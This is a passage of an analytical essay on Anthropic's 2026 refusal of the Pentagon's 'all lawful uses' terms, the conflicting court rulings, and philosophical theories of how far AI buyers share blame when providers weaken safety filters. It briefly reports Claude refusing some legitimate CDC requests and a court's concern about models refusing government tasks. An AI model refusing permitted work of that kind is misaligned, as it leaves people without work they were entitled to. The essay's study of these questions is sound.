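Suppliers' limits are still a poor substitute for law, because they are negotiated privately and a company under commercial pressure can drop them. Brown, who works for one of these suppliers, thinks the world shouldn't have to rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies for its safety. People outside the United States have the least protection. They can't vote in American elections, and Rosen notes that neither OpenAI's agreement nor Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

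## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and what followed

In February 2026, Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, and the Trump administration tried to stop other customers from dealing with it. Two courts then reached different conclusions about whether the government had acted legally.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

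American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic already gave the Pentagon looser rules than it gave commercial customers, and allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

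So even the provider that became known for refusing was willing to give up most of its restrictions for this customer.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. The surveillance ban mostly protects third parties. The weapons ban protects them too, but it also resembles a manufacturer's warning about a product's limits.

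Both bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or the risk scores recorded by the monitoring on the military version. If an agency had broken the surveillance ban, Anthropic might never have found out. The ban still had some value, because many officials would avoid a use that their contract forbade, and Anthropic could have objected if a breach became public.

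The Pentagon's main objection was that a private company shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception. He later described this as asking for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Lin described it as an offer to allow exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other control over operations.

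Both descriptions fit the same proposal, and having to call for permission would be a far bigger obstacle during an attack than before a surveillance project.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The evidence doesn't show whether the executive had a moral objection or doubted that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

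### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and prevent it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.

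Hegseth also said he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to military systems and essential to them. But the two threats work well together as bargaining tactics, because each makes it harder to refuse.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots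 to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

Agencies with no military role obeyed within days. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the housing finance regulator all cut off Claude.

On 4 March Anthropic received formal notices under two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. Both let the government exclude a supplier that it considers a supply-chain risk and limit the supplier's part in other contractors' work. Only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported, according to an early analysis in Lawfare. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

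### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one against each designation. Later that month, Judge Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252, along with Trump's and Hegseth's wider bans. On 27 August she ruled all three unlawful. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the designation under section 4713 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

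The results differ partly because the laws are worded differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin concluded that Congress had covert sabotage in mind, which doesn't describe a company that openly states its limits during a negotiation.

Section 4713 also includes the words "otherwise manipulate". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which draws on the company's request for a new hearing, reports that the D.C. Circuit took them to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so Anthropic's motives didn't matter. A provider could then be a supply-chain risk without intending harm, and Anthropic objects that the law could apply to every government contractor. That worry is reasonable because any software company arranges how its product works,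 although the government would still have to show a risk to national security.

The judges also focused on different dangers. In a four-page memo, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. In Judge Lin's court, the government didn't dispute this but argued that a future model might contain hidden changes. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models, which are equally hard to inspect.

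The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude itself. Stanciuc reports in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Judge Lin saw no sign of malice in it.

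A model can refuse a task without any action by Anthropic, so the D.C. Circuit's concern doesn't depend on a remote off switch. At a hearing in May, Katsas suggested setting aside the "kill switch" because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the Pentagon's own tests should catch many unwanted refusals before soldiers depend on the model, and competitors' models can be unpredictable too.

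The courts disagreed most directly about motive, which mattered because the government may not punish a company for criticising it. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that the government hadn't shown it would have done the same without them. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that raised the risk. The Pentagon had also accepted the same two bans for two years, during which it gave the company a top-secret clearance. The D.C. Circuit, however, concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

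The timing fits both accounts because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a business decision and a public criticism. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's account, because he demanded that Anthropic accept the clause, not that it stop talking to journalists. The breadth of the bans supports Judge Lin's, because taking Claude away from a housing regulator does not make military systems more reliable. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, which is easier to explain as a decision about military equipment.

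Finally, the courts differed on how far to defer to the Pentagon. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, partly because it could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. In April, during a war, that court had refused to suspend the designation, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances.

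On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the government, but three cases are few to base a forecast on.

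For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Under Judge Lin's ruling, other agencies can buy Claude, and military contractors can use it in the rest of their business.

### Declining to buy, bargaining and punishing

A customer who dislikes a provider's terms can decline to buy, and the provider then loses only that customer's money. Judge Lin was clear that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, and Anthropic never claimed a right to military contracts.

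A customer can also bargain by attaching conditions to a purchase, as the Pentagon did for months. Large customers can bargain hard without acting improperly. If the Pentagon had said only that it would take its $200 million elsewhere on 27 February, that would have been an ordinary business deadline.

Punishment starts when the customer uses its power over other people to make the provider lose sales unrelated to the customer's own purchase. A useful test is whether a measure would still make sense if the customer cared only about the quality of what it was buying. An airline can tell its seat maker not to use a certain foam, because passengers will sit on it. Forbidding the same foam in the sofas at the seat maker's office would make sense only if the airline wanted to hurt the foam company.

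| Government action | Who had to stop | Closest description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling its own contracts | The Pentagon | Declining to buy | Judge Lin affirmed the Pentagon's freedom to choose another supplier |
| Insisting on "all lawful uses" | Nobody | Bargaining | Anthropic refused |
| Section 4713 designation | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Disputed | Upheld, rehearing requested |
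| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | Disputed | Struck down |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Punishment | Struck down |
| Hegseth's wider ban | Military contractors, in all their business | Punishment | Struck down |
| Defense Production Act | Nobody, but Anthropic would have had to supply Claude | Compulsion | Threatened only |

The designations are hard to classify because they partly resemble what an ordinary buyer would do. The Pentagon has good reason to care whether a contractor puts Claude into a targeting system, just as the airline cares about its seats. But it could have achieved that result with a condition in its contracts. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures. A security label also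 drives away customers who have no connection to the Pentagon.

Judge Lin similarly distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power to regulate. She considered the government's actions an attempt to make a public example of Anthropic, presumably for other AI companies and defence contractors to notice. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment.

Eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, had signed agreements for classified work by May, but fear may have played little part in their decisions. Some may have wanted the money or agreed with the Pentagon, and OpenAI reached its deal before Anthropic received either formal designation.

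### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The contract itself was a small loss. It was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter, while Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Government sales make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to its prospectus.

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if every ban stayed in force, it expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", and its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients to fall by 50–100%. Most of the loss would have to come from private companies, since the government itself bought so little. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the bans. One partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to weapons.

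The multi-billion-dollar estimate was a forecast of what would happen under the full set of bans, but Judge Lin blocked the widest ones after about four weeks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also said the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This figure is the company's own estimate, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has awarded it as damages. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking judges for protection.

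The government argued that Anthropic's spring revenue growth showed its reputation hadn't suffered. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her order had already blocked the bans by then. A fast-growing company can also lose some business while its total revenue keeps rising.

Some consumers switched to Claude in March, during the dispute. To replace $100 million a year in lost business, Anthropic would need about 417,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year. To replace $2 billion, it would need more than 8 million. Someone who downloaded the free version during the news coverage and stopped using it in April would add no revenue. New users may also have come because they had just heard of Claude, not because they approved of its restrictions.

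Parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's products. By April, according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use Mythos, a model especially good at finding security flaws. The General Services Administration removed Claude from its purchasing platform in February but reached an agreement with Anthropic in October. A provider with a model that officials badly want can probably survive a refusal more easily than one whose model they can replace.

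The Pentagon has not softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. Those limits are much broader than the two bans in Judge Lin's account. Michael may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard terms for companies that build weapons, which are stricter than the ones it gave the Pentagon.

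Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell to around $88 before trading opened the next morning, still above the offer price of $83. Michael's remarks can't explain the whole decline, because the price had already dropped from a high of $115.10 the day before he spoke.

### What this says about ordinary customers

The dispute shows that a provider can refuse a powerful customer and keep growing, at least when that customer brings in little of the provider's revenue and a court blocks the most damaging penalties. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would be as firm with a customer it depended on. Losing one of its five largest customers could cost Anthropic more than thirty times as much as losing the Pentagon contract.

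Anthropic was more flexible that summer with the banks and other businesses that objected to its data retention rule. But the alternative it offered them kept much of the rule's protection, and there was no similar way to let the Pentagon conduct mass surveillance while protecting the people under surveillance. Anthropic may also care more about some restrictions than others, regardless of who objects to them.

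It's uncertain whether the refusal protected anyone. The Pentagon had another supplier the same day. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked, though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. The public argument may have encouraged OpenAI to add its explicit ban on domestic surveillance a few days later. If so, Anthropic's refusal did some good even though the Pentagon bought from someone else. But OpenAI was also under pressure from critics who had read its first contract terms, and the two effects can't be separated.

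Ordinary customers can't do most of what the government did. A bank that dislikes Anthropic's terms can leave or complain, but it can't order a hospital to stop using Claude. The closest private equivalent would be a large cloud company removing Claude from its marketplace because Anthropic had refused it an exception. Because so much of Anthropic's revenue comes through such marketplaces, the cloud company could cut Anthropic off from many other buyers.

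## Asking for an exception versus adding to general demand

The Pentagon asked Anthropic for a specific change to its terms, while most of Anthropic's customers just pay for Claude and use it. Both kinds of customer can lead a provider to loosen its safeguards. If someone gets hurt as a result, the customer who asked is usually more responsible than the ones who only paid, though the reasons for this don't apply in every case.

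Suppose a provider sells a model that can search the web, with a filter that stops it from working out where a private person lives. Three hypothetical buyers affect that filter in different ways.

A school buys standard subscriptions for its teachers and chooses the provider partly because its model refuses less often than a rival's. The school never mentions the provider's filter. A year later, the provider drops the filter for everyone because it has noticed that its less restrictive products sell better.

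A tracing firm, which finds people who owe money, asks the provider to lift the filter for its 40 employees. The provider agrees and keeps the filter for everyone else.

A phone company wants to include an AI provider's standard app in its phone contracts. It expects complaints whenever the app refuses to look someone up, so it will sign only if the provider removes the filter that causes these refusals for all users, which the provider does.

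In each case, a man then uses the model to find a woman who has moved to get away from him, and attacks her. He works for the tracing firm in the second case and is a member of the public in the other two. He is always the main wrongdoer, and the provider is responsible for its decision about the filter. The buyer's responsibility is less obvious.

### What makes someone complicit

Philosophers use the term "complicity" for contributing to someone else's wrong. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) set a fairly low threshold for it, under which people are complicit if they voluntarily and knowingly contribute to the wrong, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's aim. In a later summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they add that people who commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each bears full responsibility for it. Someone whose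 involvement has no causal effect, such as an official who pardons a crime long afterwards, may not be complicit.

Above the threshold, blame comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the theory, gives this formula:

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is, and C is the size of the contribution, which depends on how essential it was, how close it was to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. S is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is the contributor's responsibility for their own act, which depends on whether they acted freely and knew what they were doing. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a lot to the robbery, but R is zero, so the teller deserves no blame. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but under the formula a contributor can deserve blame even when S is zero.

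Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, bases accountability on intention. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which no single airman made a significant difference to the firestorm. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally took part in the collective act. He doesn't think this reasoning covers everyone who adds to a harm. In the chapter *Problematic Accountability*, he points out that people who each pollute a little aren't intentionally taking part in a collective act, so this reason for holding them accountable doesn't apply.

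In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) argues that complicity depends on cause and effect, and that accomplices change the world by changing what other people do. In his view, encouragement that has no effect on the wrongdoer may still be wrong, but it isn't complicity. Kutz (2007) replies in *Causeless complicity* that someone who gives a burglar spare tools in case the first set breaks is an accomplice even if the burglar never needs them, because the help might have made a difference.

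### How the three buyers compare

The school may realise that customers in general prefer fewer refusals, but it doesn't know that the filter exists. By Lepora and Goodin's standard it is probably not complicit, unless it ought to have known. Gardner argues that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more efficiently than other people's, which suggests why we shouldn't expect a school to investigate. A head teacher would need weeks to learn how a provider sets its filters, whereas the phone company only had to leave a clause out of its contract. The head teacher could do more good by checking how pupils use the model.

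The tracing firm and the phone company both know about the filter and can easily guess why it is there, but they know different things about the harm. Suppose removing the filter for everyone leads to an average of 20 more attacks a year. If these happen independently, the chance of a year without any is about two in a billion. A phone company that had seen those figures would know that somebody would get hurt, though not who. If one in 10,000 of the tracing firm's employees would misuse the model in a given year, a firm with 40 employees can expect one attack every 250 years, so the harm it risks will probably never happen.

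Knowing that a product will hurt somebody doesn't by itself make selling or requesting it wrong. Car makers know that people will die in their cars. The phone company could defend its request if the benefits were large enough, for example if many people used the app to find lost relatives. But it would have to show that they are, and avoiding customer complaints is a weak justification.

None of the buyers wants anyone attacked, so S is zero for all of them, but they still differ under Kutz's approach. The phone company and the provider act together when they agree to remove the filter, as do the tracing firm and the provider when they lift it for one account. The school only buys a product and takes no part in any joint decision about the filter, so its position is much like the polluters'.

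A specific request leaves the provider less to decide. The phone company named the filter and demanded its removal for everyone. If it had only complained that the model refused too much, the provider could have responded more safely by loosening a different filter or making this one more accurate. The tracing firm also named the filter, but it asked for the change only for the people who needed it. So a more specific request can make a buyer more responsible for what follows while putting fewer people at risk.

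To compare the buyers' influence, we need to know what the provider would have done without them. Lepora and Goodin define a contribution's centrality as the share of the ways a wrong could come about, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is essential. Suppose the provider had a 20% chance of removing the filter anyway, and the phone company's demand raises this to 70%. The demand is essential to 50 of those 70 percentage points, so its centrality is about 71%. The tracing firm's request has a centrality close to 100%, since the provider would never have lifted the filter for that account unprompted.

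The phone company has far more to justify than the tracing firm, even though its request was less central to the provider's decision. Its demand adds an average of 10 attacks a year (half of 20), while the tracing firm's request adds 0.004.

The tracing firm has another responsibility that has little to do with complicity. It gave its employees a powerful search tool, so it should have checked who was using it and why. If it never looked at the search records, it would be at fault even if the provider had been right to lift the filter.

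### How far a request resembles criminal solicitation

In criminal law, asking for something can be an offence in itself. Section 5.02 of the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which has influenced the criminal codes of more than thirty American states, defines the offence of solicitation. A person commits it by commanding, encouraging or requesting someone to do something specific that would be a crime, with the purpose of bringing that crime about. The offence is complete even if the other person refuses or the message never arrives, and it is usually as serious as the crime requested.

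Hawaii has a similar law, and the official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal solicitation* explains that a request has to be specific because courts might otherwise mistake an innocent remark or a political opinion for an invitation to commit a crime. It doesn't matter how much the request influenced the other person. The phone company and the school differ in roughly the same way, since only the phone company asked for something specific.

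The comparison with solicitation fails in two ways. First, asking a provider to lift a filter is usually lawful, and so is lifting it. Second, solicitation requires that the person's purpose be to bring about the crime, whereas the phone company's purpose is to avoid complaints. The attacks are a side effect for the phone company and only a risk for the tracing firm.

The Model Penal Code has a separate category, recklessness, for people who consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. This category fits some buyers better, but the tracing firm would not be reckless if its business was legitimate and it supervised its staff.

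The Code's rules on complicity suggest a closer comparison than its rules on solicitation. Suppose a passenger urges a driver to race through a town, and the driver kills a pedestrian. Under section 2.06, encouraging the dangerous driving can make the passenger an accomplice to the killing, even if they didn't want anyone to die, as long as they were as reckless about that result as the crime requires. The phone company also wanted the filter removed without wanting the harm. But racing through a town is already dangerous and illegal, while removing a filter may be reasonable. To blame the phone company as we would the passenger, we would first have to show that the provider should have kept the filter.

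### When asking is justified

Some requests for exceptions deserve praise. A security company that tests hospitals' networks may ask a provider to lift a filter on code that exploits software flaws, and some providers run programmes for this purpose. But a thief could steal an employee's password and use the unfiltered model to break into a clinic.

Lepora and Goodin think a justified contribution to wrongdoing is still a contribution to wrongdoing. They write about humanitarian work, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They would say the agency chose the lesser evil, and that its good intentions don't clear it of wrongdoing. Gardner would consider at least some justifications before calling anyone an accomplice, so a good enough reason could mean the agency wasn't complicit.

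The security company's case is easier than the aid agency's. The agency knows that the warlord will take some of the food, but the company doesn't know that anyone will steal a password. It therefore doesn't meet Lepora and Goodin's minimum condition for complicity, which is knowing that one's act contributes to a wrong. It still has to take reasonable care. If only six of its employees test networks but it requests access for all 200, the other 194 accounts give thieves more passwords to steal without helping any hospital.

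The company must also have asked for the right reason. Gardner argues that people can justify an act only by reasons they acted on. A company that wanted the filter gone because refusals were annoying can't later defend itself by pointing to the flaws it happened to find.

### When the provider refuses

If the provider had turned the phone company down, nobody would have used the app to find the woman. In Gardner's view, the phone company would not be complicit, because its request achieved nothing. The law of solicitation would treat a criminal request differently because, according to the Hawaii commentary, a person's guilt shouldn't depend on whether the other person agrees. The two views are compatible, since we can criticise the phone company for asking for something reckless without holding it responsible for an attack that never took place.

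A refused request may still have an effect later. The provider's sales staff might record that it lost a large contract with the phone company over the filter, and managers might give in when a second customer asks, partly because of that earlier loss.

The Model Penal Code allows a defence for people who ask someone else to commit a crime and then change their minds, but only if they persuade that person not to commit it or otherwise prevent it. Similarly, a buyer that regretted asking a provider to remove a filter could tell the provider it no longer wanted that. If the buyer just signed with a competitor, the provider would probably conclude that it should have removed the filter.

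### When silent purchases do more than a request

Suppose a million customers like the school buy subscriptions, and their purchases together make the provider 80% likely to drop the filter, up from 20%. That adds an average of 12 attacks a year, more than the 10 from the phone company's demand. But each customer's average share is only 0.000012 attacks a year, or about one attack every 83,000 years.

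The distinction between asking for an exception and simply buying concerns what each buyer knew and could have prevented, not how much harm buyers do as a group. The phone company knew about the filter and could have prevented most of the extra risk by dropping one demand. No single school could have done anything comparable, and most schools didn't know there was a risk to prevent.

These theories have difficulty explaining how the customers as a group could be responsible. By Lepora and Goodin's standard, most of the million customers lack the necessary knowledge, and those who have it contribute almost nothing. Kutz's theory requires them to have intentionally taken part in a joint act, and they didn't. Gardner's requires each customer to have made a difference, and nearly all of them may have made none. It would be strange to conclude that 12 attacks a year are no concern of the buyers,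 but any responsibility the schools have must be of a kind that doesn't involve blame.

Buying silently doesn't always excuse a customer, either. A company might know about the filter, want it gone, and have learned that the provider watches its account closely. If it moves half of its business to a less restrictive rival without saying anything, expecting the provider to understand why, it has effectively made a request. Its responsibility should be close to the phone company's, although an outsider would find it much harder to prove.

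### When rivals will ask anyway

The phone company might reply that two competitors were demanding the same thing, so the filter would have disappeared anyway. If any one of the three demands would be enough, the phone company's demand is decisive only when both competitors drop out. If each has an independent 10% chance of dropping out, the probability of that is 1%. Measured by centrality, the phone company's contribution is then close to zero. But all three companies can make the same calculation, even though the filter was removed because of their combined demands.

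Gardner discusses this defence in the case of an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. Gardner replies that the dealer has to justify his own deals, and can point to the deals he prevented only if he sold arms in order to prevent them, which few arms dealers do. By the same reasoning, the phone company could defend itself if it had asked for a limited change, such as having the app reveal a person's town but not their street, in order to prevent a competitor's more dangerous one. It can't use its competitors as an excuse for asking for the same change they wanted.

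Kutz would reject the defence more directly, since he doesn't think an accomplice has to make a difference. His answer seems simpler here, because Gardner has to maintain that the arms dealer makes a difference in the relevant sense even when the number of arms sold stays the same, which stretches the ordinary meaning of "makes a difference". On either view, the phone company remains responsible for a demand it chose to make. But the presence of competitors does affect how much the company should sacrifice to keep the filter in place. If refusing to take part would harm the company greatly and save no one, we can't reasonably expect as much of it.

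### Whether the provider's choice breaks the chain

All three buyers could object that the provider made the decision. It employs people to study these risks, it controls the filter, and it was free to say no. If someone else's free and informed choice comes between a request and the harm, perhaps the person who made the request isn't responsible for that harm.

Gardner's example of a hired killer is a good reply. Someone who pays for a murder causes it through the killer, who is still fully responsible. The killer might have changed his mind, but the wind might also have changed after someone threw a ball, and we still say the throw caused the window to break. Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, likewise rejects the argument that accomplices don't cause harm because the principal's act is an intervening cause. Blomberg argues that one person can be to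 blame for another's intentional act without having performed it. The provider can therefore bear a great deal of responsibility without reducing the phone company's, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity.

Kaiserman goes further and proposes that for every crime of causing a harm, the law should add a crime of contributing to that harm, whether or not the contribution passes through someone else's actions. Applied to buyers, this would remove any special protection they get from the provider's involvement. Their responsibility would depend on the size of their contribution, so the school would still bear very little.

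Unlike the hired killer's client, however, the phone company did not ask for the attack, and both the provider and the attacker made choices after its request. Gardner accepts that an abnormal action can break the causal chain, and a violent attack is abnormal in everyday life. But the filter existed to prevent this kind of attack, so the phone company can hardly claim that nobody could have expected one.

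The objection is more convincing when a buyer relies on the provider's expertise. A patient who asks for an antibiotic expects the doctor to refuse if the drug would be unsafe, and if the doctor prescribes it anyway, we mostly blame the doctor. The tracing firm can make this argument if it described its work honestly and left the provider free to refuse, but not if it hid that it never checks its employees' searches, because the provider needed to know that.

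The phone company made refusal expensive. It acted more like an employer than a patient. Suppose an employer tells the company doctor to pass every worker as fit or lose the contract. The doctor should still refuse, but if the doctor passes a sick driver who then crashes, the employer can't defend itself by saying that it trusted the doctor's independent judgment.

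## Buyers' shared responsibility for an unsafe market

A million schools that buy AI subscriptions can together lead a provider to drop a filter, even though no single school is to blame for the attacks that follow. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the social connection model of responsibility for situations like this in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Under this model, anyone whose actions contribute to a process with unjust results shares a responsibility to change that process, even if they have done nothing wrong.

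Young contrasted this with the liability model, which courts use. We look for a particular person or company whose voluntary act caused a harm and who knew what they were doing, then blame them, punish them or make them pay. Young wanted to keep this approach for specific wrongs, which could include a buyer's reckless demand that a provider remove a filter. But she thought it couldn't address what she called structural injustice, in which ordinary behaviour by many people puts a large group under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities.

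In the book, Young imagines Sandy, a single mother who has to move because her landlord sells the building to a developer. Sandy can't find an affordable home within reach of her job. The landlord, the estate agents and the other tenants may all have behaved acceptably, but she is still at risk of becoming homeless.

### Clothes made in sweatshops

Young's best-known example is the clothing industry. In an earlier version of the essay, Young (2005) describes factories where employees, mostly women and girls, work 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for much less than the legal minimum wage. The factory's owner, the obvious person to blame, can reply that a competitor would take the orders if the factory paid more.

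Several companies stand between the shops that sell the clothes and the factories that make them. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised many small factories, and some of the work went to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

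Factory wages often make up less than 6% of the retail price, or less than $1.20 of a $20 shirt. Many shoppers would presumably pay another $1.20 to double those wages, but nobody offers them the choice. A factory that doubled wages on its own would probably lose its orders to a cheaper one.

Young blames managers who break labour laws and governments that could enforce those laws but don't. She thinks it is usually wrong to blame shoppers, but that they are also wrong to claim the working conditions have nothing to do with them.

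### The five features of shared responsibility

Under the liability model, finding the guilty party usually clears everyone else. In Young's approach, a court can convict a manager who hires thugs to beat workers, but the brands and shoppers still share responsibility for conditions across the industry. Likewise, if a man uses an AI model to find and attack a woman, his conviction doesn't restore the filter that would have stopped him or change the demand that made removing it profitable.

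Courts generally treat normal practice as acceptable and look for departures from it, but Young also judges the background conditions, including normal practice itself. In the clothing industry, normal practice includes spending more on advertising than on safe factories. Young's approach also calls into question ordinary habits in the AI market that break no rule, such as a purchasing department giving no weight to harm to strangers, or a user marking down a justified refusal.

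This kind of responsibility is mainly about preventing future harm. A court can make a company pay for an oil spill, which is a single event, but sweatshops are an ongoing process, and Young expects that for every one that closes, two more will probably open elsewhere. Similarly, an AI provider could compensate the victim of one attack and still have a commercial reason to weaken the next model's safeguards. Buyers therefore need to work out how to change that incentive, which they can do without knowing whether their own subscriptions contributed to a particular attack.

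The responsibility is also shared. Each person bears part of it, but nobody can identify which part of the harm came from which purchase.

Finally, people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. A single shopper who boycotts a brand won't change a factory, but a large group can. In 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several labour standards. A thousand schools could similarly agree to buy only from AI providers that publish tests of how their models might harm outsiders.

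### Where AI differs from clothing

Garment workers are suffering now, whereas much of the harm from AI is a risk. Young's theory partly accommodates this difference, because her definition includes being under threat, so Sandy's situation is unjust before she loses her home. But anyone can judge Sandy's risk by comparing her wages with local rents. It is much harder to estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a bioweapon, so buyers can reasonably disagree about how unsafe the market is. Young's theory doesn't settle that disagreement, and a buyer who thinks most refusals are mistakes could accept all of it and still campaign for fewer refusals.

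AI buyers may also be among the victims, since a criminal can use a model against someone who subscribes to it. Young thinks victims can share responsibility too, including sweatshop workers for changing their industry. The risk of being harmed also gives buyers a selfish reason to cooperate. In the earlier example, a safeguard left its user $6 a month worse off but saved other people $20. If those people are all fellow buyers and everyone keeps the safeguard, each buyer gains $14 a month on average. But any buyer who drops it gains another $6, so without an agreement they may all drop it and lose the $14.

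It is also unclear who would speak for the victims. Garment workers can organise, and Young reports research suggesting that employers' monitoring schemes often fail when they don't properly involve the workers. The future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack don't know who they are. Buyers who campaign on their behalf may concentrate on the dangers they can most easily imagine facing themselves.

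Some groups are easier to identify. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies Young's ideas to the tests that providers use to compare AI models. It discusses people who write and label test data for low and unstable pay, and speakers of languages that the most popular benchmarks leave out. The data workers are in a similar position to garment workers, but weak safeguards do not cause their problems or those of the speakers.

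Branford and Kraft also use the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between pure, avoidable and deliberate structural injustice. Pure structural injustice arises from acceptable behaviour without anyone intending it. Structural injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change the structure but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it in place for their own gain. Branford and Kraft consider the injustices of benchmarking avoidable because the leading technology companies could change how the field evaluates models.

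The pressure towards weaker safeguards is probably avoidable as well. J.C. Penney alone had thousands of suppliers, but only a handful of companies make frontier models. Those companies could greatly reduce the pressure by agreeing on common safeguards, although one that acted alone might lose customers. McKeown holds that powerful agents have a moral responsibility to change the structures they can. By that reasoning, the providers and their largest customers have the greatest responsibility for safeguards, though smaller buyers may still have some.

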